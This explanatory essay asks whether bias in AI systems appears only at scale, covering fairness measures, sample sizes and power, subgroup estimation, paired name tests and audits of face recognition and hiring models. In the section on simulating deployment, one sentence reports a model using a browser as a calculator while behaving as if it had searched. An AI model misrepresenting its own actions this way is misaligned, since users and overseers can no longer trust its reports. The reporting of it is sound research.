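# Whether bias in deployed AI systems shows only at scale, and what monitoring for group disparities requires

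## Group disparities and how they are measured

Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort job applications, city governments use them to select welfare claims to investigate, and many people ask chatbots questions. Such a system is biased, roughly, if it serves some groups of people worse than others. Developers look for bias before they release a system, but some of it is discovered only afterwards. This has led to the claim that bias in AI shows only at scale, once a system has handled thousands or millions of cases.

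The claim that bias shows only at scale can mean three things. A difference between groups may be so rare or so small that a test of ordinary size misses it. A difference may be large in one job or task but disappear in an average over all of them. Or a difference may arise only when real people use the system in real conditions, so that no earlier test, however large, could have found it. A larger test can detect rare or small differences, and breaking down existing data by job or task can reveal differences hidden by averaging, but neither helps with differences that arise only in live use.

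A group disparity is a difference between groups of people in what a system gives them or in how often it makes errors about them. The term is neutral, since a disparity is not necessarily unlawful or unfair.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate against any individual because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), employers can also be liable for some neutral-looking practices that fall more heavily on one group, which lawyers call disparate impact. A disparity alone does not establish liability. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that argues for sharply narrowing this liability, sets out the steps. The complainant must show that a particular practice of the employer causes the disparity.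 The employer may answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that an Alaska salmon cannery's employment figures, which showed mostly nonwhite workers in the cannery jobs and mostly white workers in the others, did not make a case on their own. An employer who turns down even one applicant because of race breaks the law, even if the group figures match.

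*Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023), an overview of the field, lists group fairness and individual fairness as separate families of definitions. Group fairness compares rates across groups, while individual fairness requires that two people who are alike in the relevant respects get the same treatment. A system that wrongly rejects one in ten qualified applicants from every group has no group disparity in that error, but it is still unfair to each qualified applicant it rejects.

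### Deciding about people and answering them

Much of the older work on algorithmic fairness concerns systems that decide whom to interview, whose welfare claim to investigate, or who gets a loan. A chatbot mostly answers the person who is typing. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study of ChatGPT by its maker OpenAI, calls fairness to the people a system ranks or judges "third-person" fairness, and fairness to the user "first-person" fairness.

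Group disparities are easier to measure in systems that make decisions than in chatbots. A credit model approves or rejects each applicant, so anyone with the records can compare approval rates across groups. Eloundou and colleagues point out that statistical parity, which requires these rates to be equal, makes sense only for decisions of this kind. A chatbot that helps someone write a CV makes no such decision, so a researcher must first choose which feature of its answers to count, and different choices can give different results.

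Eloundou and colleagues measured group disparities in several ways. They compared the quality of answers, such as their accuracy. They looked for harmful stereotypes with a counterfactual test, which gives a system the same input twice and changes only a group signal, in this case the user's name. If Mary and John send the same message, and the chatbot suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John, the pair of answers may reinforce a stereotype. But one such pair proves little, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, and another run might reverse the suggestions. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. They also looked for broader differences in style, such as simpler language for one group, which they could detect only across several thousand chats.

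Whether a chatbot helps make decisions about people depends on how it is used rather than on the product itself. A recruiter can paste CVs into a chatbot and ask for a ranking, although OpenAI's usage policies prohibit high-stakes automated decisions in areas that affect a person's safety, rights or well-being. Even ordinary help can affect a third person, such as a colleague for whom the user is writing a reference letter.

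### Four measures on one table

Group disparities in decisions can be defined exactly. In an invented example, an employer needs drivers with a particular licence and receives 200 applications, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. A system reads each application, predicts whether the applicant holds the licence, and rejects anyone it predicts does not hold it. A clerk then checks all 200 names against the official register.

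| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and holds the licence | 75 | 50 |
| Passed, but lacks the licence | 5 | 10 |
| Rejected, and lacks the licence | 15 | 30 |
| Rejected, but holds the licence | 5 | 10 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision:

selection rate = applicants passed ÷ all applicants in the group

For group A it is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%, and for group B it is 60%. The impact ratio compares the two:

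impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Here it is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75.

That number falls below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a well-known American standard. The rule is part of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, adopted with three other agencies. Under the rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 will "generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 1978). A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The Office of Legal Counsel considers the guidelines unconstitutional, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact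 Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review. The ratio can still be used to measure disparities if the guidelines are rescinded.

Researchers often turn the rule into two conditions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and a standard test also makes chance an unlikely explanation. The test divides the gap between two selection rates by the size of gap that chance would typically produce:

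z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. The invented employer's figures give a z of about 3.1, so they meet both conditions. If each group had only ten applicants, with eight selected from one and six from the other, the ratio would still be 0.75 but z would be about 1.0, so the number of cases matters as much as the ratio.

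Bommasani and colleagues studied about four million applications screened by pymetrics, a firm whose algorithms judge applicants by how they play online games. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, well above the threshold, but analyzing each position separately gives a different result.

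Selection rates take no account of whether the decisions were right. For that one needs error rates, and the usual vocabulary treats the thing that a system looks for as the "positive". In the example the system looks for missing licences, so a false positive is an applicant whom it rejects despite the licence. (In a system that looks for good candidates, a false positive would be an unsuitable person whom it recommends, and the error would work in that person's favour. It is worth checking which way round a study has it.) Two rates start from the same false positives and divide them by different totals:

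false positive rate = wrongly rejected ÷ everyone who holds the licence

false discovery rate = wrongly rejected ÷ everyone rejected

A licensed driver about to apply can use the false positive rate to estimate how likely the system is to reject them by mistake. The rate is 5 ÷ 80, or 6.25%, in group A and 10 ÷ 60, or 16.7%, in group B. A manager reviewing the rejections can use the false discovery rate, which is the share of rejections that are mistakes. It is 25% in both groups (5 ÷ 20 in group A and 10 ÷ 40 in group B).

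The employer can therefore truthfully report that rejections are equally reliable in both groups, even though the system is more than two and a half times as likely to mistakenly reject a licensed driver in group B as one in group A.

The measures also require different data. The impact ratio can be computed from just the decisions and the applicants' groups. The two error rates also require information on whether each decision was correct, which few employers have because they seldom learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

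### Why the measures conflict

The disagreement in the table comes from a difference in base rates, meaning how common the thing that the system looks for is in each group. In group A, 20 of 100 applicants lack the licence; in group B, 40 do. To see why this matters, take the share of a whole group that the system wrongly rejects, which is 5% for A and 10% for B. There are two ways to calculate it, and they must agree:

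share rejected × false discovery rate = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For group A, 20% × 25% equals 6.25% × 80%. For group B, 40% × 25% equals 16.7% × 60%. If the two groups had the same share rejected, false discovery rate and false positive rate, the left side of the equation would be the same for both, as would the false positive rate on the right, so their base rates would have to be equal too. If the base rates differ, at least one of the three measures must also differ, unless the system never wrongly rejects anyone.

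Amsterdam met this problem with real applicants. The city built a model to predict which welfare applications deserved investigation, took considerable trouble to make it fair, and opened its work to outside journalists. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
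|---|---|---|
| Share flagged for investigation | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the false positive rate but Dutch applicants worse by the false discovery rate, which means that flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The city chose to equalise the measure in the last row because it considered an unjustified investigation a burden that the groups should bear evenly. This reasoning is sensible, since investigators could demand bank statements and visit people at home, but the choice of measure also changed how large the disparity appeared. Non-Dutch applicants fared about 30% worse than Dutch applicants on the city's measure and about 70% worse on the false positive rate.

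The figures imply that the city's own staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones to deserve investigation. Lighthouse Reports raises the possibility that caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants in the past investigations used to train the model. If so, bias produced part of the difference in base rates, and any error rate that treats the staff's judgements as correct will understate the harm.

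When the city adjusted the model to narrow the gap in false positives, the gap in false discovery rates grew. Lighthouse Reports calls this trade-off mathematically guaranteed and says that reducing bias on one measure will "invariably" increase it on another. That claim is slightly stronger than the equation supports. Groups with different base rates cannot match on every measure, but a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes of every kind and can narrow several gaps at once. The adjustment also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The arithmetic did not require this effect, which was particular to this model and could be found only by measuring the other groups too.

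### Rare harms and the direction of a ratio

The four-fifths rule suits decisions that favour a sizeable share of applicants, as hiring screens usually do, but it fails badly for rare harms. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of users in group A and 0.2% in group B. The harm rate in group B is twice that in group A, but the ratio of the harm-free rates, 99.8% to 99.9%, is 0.999. Applied to the harm-free rates, the four-fifths rule would not flag a disparity until the harm rate in group B passed 20%, about 200 times the rate in group A.

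A ratio of harm rates also has a weakness, because it would still be 2 if the harm befell one person in a million in group A and two in a million in group B. It is safer to report both rates and the difference between them. In the earlier example, the difference is one extra harmful answer per thousand people in group B, or a thousand per million. Chatbot studies deal with rates in this range. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers to randomly chosen English prompts. (Each pair already compares a female name with a male name, so there are no separate rates for women and men.) More than 99.9% of pairs were therefore free of such stereotypes, and that figure would barely change if the stereotypes became twice as common.

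### Pre-launch tests and production data

A pre-launch test is any measurement made before the system affects real users or applicants. Production data are the records of real use after launch: inputs, outputs and, where known, what happened next.

A pre-launch test can use real cases, as long as the results don't affect anyone. In its pre-launch test, Amsterdam ran its model on applications that residents had made between April 2021 and March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. From June to August 2023, the city ran the model on all incoming applications, and people it flagged could face an investigation. The records from those months are therefore production data, even though the city called the exercise a pilot. Eloundou and colleagues combined real and test data by taking messages that users had sent to ChatGPT and generating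 new answers to them under invented names.

In a test, the tester controls the input, can change a name and nothing else, and often knows the right answer beforehand. Production data reflect the real mix of people and requests, but they often lack the person's group and the truth about the case, which the measures above depend on. Methods for working with production data are still unsettled. A report by the US standards agency on the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment (NIST, 2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review, and recorded repeated calls for more guidance.

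## How many cases it takes to detect a rare or small difference

The simplest argument that bias shows only at scale is about sample size. Developers test a system on a few hundred or a few thousand inputs before launch, and a test of that size will usually miss a rare or small disparity, so only the volume of live use can reveal it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about harmful behaviour in general. Test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Even if the test queries perfectly resemble live ones, testing will probably miss a fault that occurs once in a million queries, and that fault will almost certainly appear after launch.

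Most of this argument is right. The weak step is the last one, which concludes that only live use can reveal a disparity because a small test misses it. How weak that step is depends on the size of the disparity, the size of the group and how much the tester controls the inputs.

### Chance variation and statistical power

Suppose a hiring system selects half of all applicants from each of two groups. In a test with 100 applicants from each group, the number selected will rarely be 50 in both. Chance alone will produce a gap of seven percentage points or more in over a third of these tests.

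The z threshold of 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, which means that if the groups' true selection rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large in about one test in twenty. With 100 applicants per group and selection rates around one half, the observed gap must reach about 14 percentage points to meet the threshold. If the system's true selection rates are 50% for group A and 40% for group B, the test will detect the disparity only about 30% of the time. This probability of detecting a difference of a given size, if it exists, is the test's statistical power. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

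The number of cases needed in each group follows from a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true rates in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the aim of 80% power, and the square of their sum is 7.84. The expression in square brackets measures how much the results vary from case to case. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a more general formula and advise treating its results as rough approximations.

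| True rates | p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) | (p₁ − p₂)² | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 0.49 | 0.01 | about 385 |
| 50% and 52% | 0.4996 | 0.0004 | about 9,800 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.002995 | 0.000001 | about 23,500 |

The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a two-point gap takes about 25 times as many cases to detect as a ten-point gap. A modest test can therefore detect a ten-point gap but not a two-point one.

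For the rare fault in the last row, a test with 23,500 responses per group would produce, on average, about 23 or 24 faults in one group and 47 in the other. With 1,000 responses per group, the averages would be one and two, and in about two tests out of five the worse-off group would show no more faults than the other. A developer who saw such a result could easily conclude that the system treated the groups alike, or even that the disparity ran the other way.

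Comparing error rates usually takes more people than comparing selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only some of the people. To compare how often a system wrongly rejects licensed drivers, an employer can use only the applicants who hold a licence. For a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues found that comparing true positive rates (how often the model recognises people who do have a high income) took about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

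Common test suites contain far fewer cases than this. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used suites for language models, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Distinguishing a 1% harm rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 4,700 prompts on each side of the comparison. Even with a more lenient one-sided test, the suites had between 15% and 59% power to detect that difference. Kaur considered comparisons between two models, but the arithmetic is the same for two groups of users served by one model.

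### What a clean result rules out

Tests often find no faults. If a fault occurs once in every thousand responses, 1,000 independent tests have a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing it. Finding nothing wrong in 1,000 prompts is therefore only weak evidence that a fault of that frequency is absent.

When a test finds no faults, the rule of three estimates how high the fault rate could still be. If a fault has rate p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So after 1,000 trials with no faults, rates of up to about 0.3% are still reasonably possible. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe because they have not yet seen it go wrong. They gave it for samples of more than 30.

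By the same rule, finding no harmful answers in either of two groups is not evidence that the system treats them equally. If a chatbot gives 1,000 harmless answers to women and 1,000 to men, its true rate of harmful answers could still be close to zero for one sex and a few in a thousand for the other.

Small tests tend to miss a fault that occurs once in a thousand cases, but they usually catch one that occurs once in a hundred. Kaur calculates that at a true rate of 1%, a suite of 520 prompts has only a 0.5% chance of producing no harmful output, and 299 prompts are enough to bring that chance below 5%.

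These figures assume that the prompts are independent, which they seldom are. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one well will probably handle the others well too. Adding another twenty rewordings of the same question therefore adds little information. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

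### Small groups

The table above assumes that the tester has equally many cases from both groups. Live users do not arrive in equal numbers. Singh and colleagues' formula for the total covers this case by dividing each group's variation by its share of the sample:

total = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ s₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ s₂] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose the affected group makes up 1% of a chatbot's users and receives a harmful answer 0.2% of the time, against 0.1% for everyone else. Detecting this difference would take about 1.6 million responses, of which only about 16,000 would go to the affected group. Most of the others would be surplus, because the majority's rate would be known quite precisely long before that point.

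This apparently strong support for the claim about scale depends on sampling groups in the proportions in which they occur among users. A tester who can choose how many cases to draw from each group needs the fewest by sampling each in proportion to how variable its results are, which here means taking about 59% of the cases from the affected group. The total then falls from 1.6 million to about 46,000. That is still a large test, but a company that can generate answers automatically can run it.

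Choosing each group's share of the sample helps only if enough members of the small group exist or the tester can simulate them. A chatbot tester can attach a name associated with that group to as many messages as needed. But an employer whose last 50,000 applicants included 500 people from the group has at most 500 cases from it, however it samples.

If a group is too small, no result can demonstrate a disparity. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a system refuses 90% of people overall, a group must have at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the result counts as significant evidence that the system disadvantages the group. So many are needed because refusals are common in such a system, and ten out of ten would happen by chance about 35% of the time. If the system refuses only half of people overall,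 nine refusals out of ten are enough.

### Intersections of sex, race and age

A system may work acceptably for women overall and for older people overall but still fail older women from one ethnic minority. Checking for this means dividing the data by several characteristics at once, which quickly makes the groups small. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) give an example from hospital records of people with diabetes. Their test set of 5,000 patients included 2,689 women. Of these, 620 were over 80, and 6 of those were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by sex, four age bands and four ethnic categories produced 32 subgroups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients.

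Medical data seem typical in this respect. *KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for checking clinical risk models, has 78 subgroups with a median of 308 patients, and its smallest intersection, Black patients without insurance, has 30. By the formula, if the rates are near one half, a test has 80% power only for gaps of at least about 26 percentage points with 30 patients and 8 points with 308, even when the comparison population is so large that its rate is practically certain.

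Live use does not easily solve this either. If the chatbot's 1% group splits evenly by two sexes and four age bands, each of the eight subgroups is 0.125% of users, and detecting the same doubled rate in one of them takes about 12.5 million responses.

Statisticians therefore try to borrow strength, which means using the results of other subgroups to improve the estimate for a small one. In the simplest hierarchical method, each subgroup's estimate lies somewhere between its own observed rate and the overall rate:

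estimate = overall rate + w × (subgroup's own rate − overall rate)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ² is how much the true rates vary between subgroups, σ² is how much the results vary from case to case, and n is the number of cases in the subgroup. The weight w is close to 0 when a subgroup has few cases and close to 1 when it has many, at which point the estimate depends almost entirely on the subgroup's own results.

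In an invented example, a medical model errs for 20% of patients, and the true error rates of subgroups typically differ from that average by about five points. If the model errs for three of the six patients in a subgroup, the raw estimate of the subgroup's error rate is 50%. The weight w on that raw estimate is only about 0.09, so the adjusted estimate is 22.6%. If the model erred for 300 of 600 patients, w would be about 0.9 and the adjusted estimate 47%.

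Herlihy and colleagues propose a regression with a term for each sex, age band and ethnic category, and a separate term for every full combination, such as Hispanic women over 80. A penalty shrinks terms that the data do not clearly support. Without a penalty, the method returns each subgroup's raw rate, and a very heavy penalty gives all subgroups the same rate. The researchers choose the penalty that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

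On the hospital data, this method gave much more accurate estimates than treating each subgroup separately, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Certainty improved less. The confidence intervals, which show the range of rates compatible with the data, narrowed by at most 20%. A 20% narrowing is equivalent to having a little over 50% more data, so six patients would provide about as much information as nine.

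These methods assume that related subgroups resemble each other. If the model serves Hispanic women over 80 badly for reasons that do not apply to other women, other Hispanic patients or other people over 80, the estimate for them will move towards the better results of those groups and partly hide the problem. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe this kind of disadvantage, which Black women faced and which could not be explained by race discrimination or sex discrimination alone. Borrowing strength is therefore a reasonable way to decide which groups to examine next, but a poor basis for assuring a small group that the model serves it well.

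Sometimes the data are inconclusive. Herlihy and colleagues detected no difference between subgroups in how often their model missed patients who were later readmitted to hospital, but they concluded that their samples were too small to show whether the model served the groups equally well.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the opposite mistake, "fairness overfitting", in which a developer trains a model to remove gaps that arose only by chance in small subgroups, making the model less accurate for no benefit. The paper's proposed score counts only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain. If an observed gap is 15 points and its confidence interval runs from 4 to 26, the score is 4. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero. A score of zero means that a disparity is unproven, so anyone reading a dashboard of these scores would need to know that one may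 still exist.

### What a tester gains by choosing the inputs

Nearly all of the large numbers above are based on the assumption that cases arrive in their natural mix. The main objection to the argument from scale is that testers can write the inputs themselves. They can concentrate on the kinds of request where a fault is common, produce as many cases from a small group as they like, and submit the same input once for each group. If a well-designed test can detect a difference that would otherwise take a huge sample to find, then the failure of small, careless tests is weak evidence that one must wait for live use.

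Submitting the same input twice is the most powerful of these options. If a system recommends about half of all CVs for interview and favours group A by one percentage point, 51% to 50%, detecting the gap with separate sets of CVs takes about 39,000 per group. CVs differ in quality, and in smaller samples chance differences in quality between the groups would obscure a one-point gap.

A counterfactual test removes that luck, because the same CVs go in under names from both groups. Most pairs of decisions agree, and they contribute nothing to the gap. Suppose that the system favours the group A version in 1.5% of pairs and the group B version in 0.5%. Writing b and c for these two shares, the formula becomes:

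pairs = 7.84 × [b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

The number of pairs required is 7.84 × 0.0199 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,560. That is about 3,120 decisions instead of 78,000, or 96% fewer.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of pairing, though, because it assumes a decision that goes each way about half the time. Pairing cancels the variation that the two versions share, and when outcomes are rare there is little to cancel. If a fault occurs in 1.5% of answers to one group and 0.5% of answers to the other, an unpaired test needs only about 1,550 cases per group, and pairing reduces that number only if the same inputs tend to trigger the fault for both groups. For rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, pairing reduces the requirement from about 23,500 cases per group to about 7,800 pairs in the best case, where every input that produces a fault for the first group also produces one for the second. In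 the worst case, where the faults never coincide, pairing does not reduce the requirement at all.

Pairing therefore lets small tests detect small differences in common decisions. For rare faults, it reduces the number of cases needed by at most a factor of three in this example, and testers gain more by finding the requests that provoke the faults. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs on random prompts, but in more than 2% on average when they asked an older model to write stories.

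A chatbot's answers to the same question also vary at random. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "prediction noise" from the variation that comes from the choice of questions, and finds that prediction noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. Testers can reduce it by generating several answers to each question and averaging. On a set of 164 programming questions, an unpaired comparison of two models could detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared models rather than groups of users, but a tester who compares answers to two names faces the same two kinds of noise. Averaging cannot show how a model would answer questions outside the set, however many answers testers generate.

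Much of this is ordinary experimental practice that AI testers have been slow to adopt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing results question by question and calculating beforehand whether a test has enough statistical power to detect the difference it is meant to measure.

Paired inputs cannot reveal every disparity. The tester must already have an idea of which group signal matters and which requests to try. The two inputs must also differ only in that signal, which is easy to arrange with a name on a CV but much harder with a dialect or a disability that shapes everything a person writes. And because the test measures how the system responds to the signal, it can miss a disparity that comes from real differences between the groups' requests.

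### Generating volume before launch

A developer can produce many cases before release to look for faults that are too rare or unexpected for a small designed test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The researchers take people's conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in as few as three replies per 100,000.

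The forecasts were useful but rough. With recent conversations, the predicted rates were off by a factor of about 1.75 on average. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it used the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

The study measured how often models misbehave and did not compare groups of users. A 1.75-fold error would make it much harder to detect a rate that is twice as high for one group, although any error that affected both groups equally would cancel out of the ratio between their rates. A developer could also replay each conversation under two different names, which would combine a large sample with paired comparisons, much as Eloundou and colleagues did with up to 20,000 opening messages for each type of task.

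Jones and colleagues offer a way to learn about rare events from fewer queries. They estimate the probability that each query will produce a bad answer, which may be tiny but is rarely zero, rather than recording only whether it did. They then use the ten riskiest queries in a small test to extrapolate to the riskiest query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that some user will eventually get a dangerous answer, but far too coarse to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the live ones.

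So developers can get test cases from sources other than live use, though most of those cases originally came from live use too. The conversations that OpenAI replays, for example, came from people using its earlier products. A company launching its first chatbot has no such archive. It could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but Williams and colleagues' average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when they used 100,000 WildChat conversations per model.

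The argument that bias shows only at scale is strongest for extremely rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Showing that such a failure was twice as common in one group as in another would take about 235 million conversations per group, which only the largest services could collect.

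Most organisations that use AI to make decisions about people are much smaller than that, and live use may give them fewer cases than a test would. An employer that screens 2,000 applicants a year, half from each group, would need almost ten years of decisions to detect a difference between selection rates of 50% and 52%. If the difference comes from how the system responds to names, a tester with a few thousand paired CVs could find it before the employer started using the system.

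## What controlled tests find before launch, and what real requests add

Researchers have found some of the largest group disparities on record in AI with small tests, which counts against the claim that bias shows only at scale. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial face analysis products on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. Face analysis software guesses attributes such as a person's sex from a photograph. The products got the sex of lighter-skinned men wrong at most 0.8% of the time, but were wrong up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women.

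A gap that wide takes very little data to find. The sample-size formula from the previous section gives about 16 faces per group, and although the formula is unreliable for such small samples, a few dozen faces would have been plenty. Developers lacked a suitable mix of photographs. In the two standard collections Buolamwini and Gebru examined, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so the researchers assembled a new collection balanced by sex and skin type. By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon's product, which was not in the original test, still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

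### Face recognition

Those figures are now old, and guessing a person's sex is a different task from face recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. But in 2019 NIST, the US standards agency, reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it examined also differed in accuracy between groups.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which reports the agency's continuing tests, separates two kinds of error. An algorithm can fail to match two photographs of the same person, often because of poor lighting or a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person. It can also match photographs of two different people. The rate of these false matches differs between groups even when the photographs are excellent, because some algorithms give pairs of strangers from one group higher similarity scores than pairs from another. A laboratory can measure that difference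 before launch. Failures to match are harder to predict because they depend partly on the camera's placement and setup.

British police use face recognition to search about 19 million custody photographs for unknown suspects. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the algorithm on 401 volunteers recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in a reference database of about 180,000 images, so any match was a mistake. At one setting of the match threshold, the algorithm returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

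The White figure can be based on only one or two false matches, so the exact ratio between the groups means little, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The people at risk are those whose custody photographs the search wrongly returns. A stricter threshold eliminated the false matches but made the algorithm miss more of the people who were in the database, and it missed Black volunteers most often.

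According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police have been able to run these searches since 2013 and now run about 25,000 a month, but the government did not order this test until winter 2023. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that Home Office tests in 2022 had found more false positives among women than men. In both cases a test exposed the disparity. Live searches are poorly suited to exposing it because the police seldom know whether the person they are looking for is in the database.

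Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the disparity in September 2024 and raised the threshold, then reversed the decision the next month after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office has since procured a replacement, which it says can run at settings with no significant difference between groups.

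### Names on CVs

The usual test for bias in language models comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers matching CVs under White-sounding and Black-sounding names and counted the replies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used this method to test 14 models. They took 6,006 real American job advertisements and wrote four pairs of applicants for each, with the two applicants in a pair identical except for their names. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered yes or no to offering a telephone interview. That made 24,024 pairs per model for race, and twice as many for sex.

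The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, said yes to White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. This is slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment had found among human recruiters at 108 large American firms. No later model significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, although two of those nine results do not survive a correction for testing so many models. The remaining four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar, with one much larger gap:

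| Model | Race gap, in percentage points | Sex gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | none detectable | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | none detectable | none detectable |

Gao and colleagues used far more pairs than they needed to detect the difference in the first row. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the two applicants different answers in 1,396 pairs and favored the White applicant in 953 of them. With those proportions, the formula for paired tests gives about 1,000 pairs for 80% power, though the real number would be somewhat higher if several pairs shared an advertisement. An employer could have run a test of that size in an afternoon before using the model on real applicants.

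Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training shifted models from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality. This is plausible, but their evidence that models first favoured White names comes from a single 2023 model. They also point out that favouring either group is unequal treatment.

A more recent test, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found much less. They sent 40,726 requests to five models current at the time, covering job applications, consumer credit and hospital triage. They took 12 applicant profiles for each area from a public collection, put names of different races and both sexes on them, and asked for a score, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. They chose 36 comparisons between groups in advance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring,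 the models shortlisted 56% of applicants overall, and the gap between groups was 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. Black-named applicants scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which may be a real but tiny advantage.

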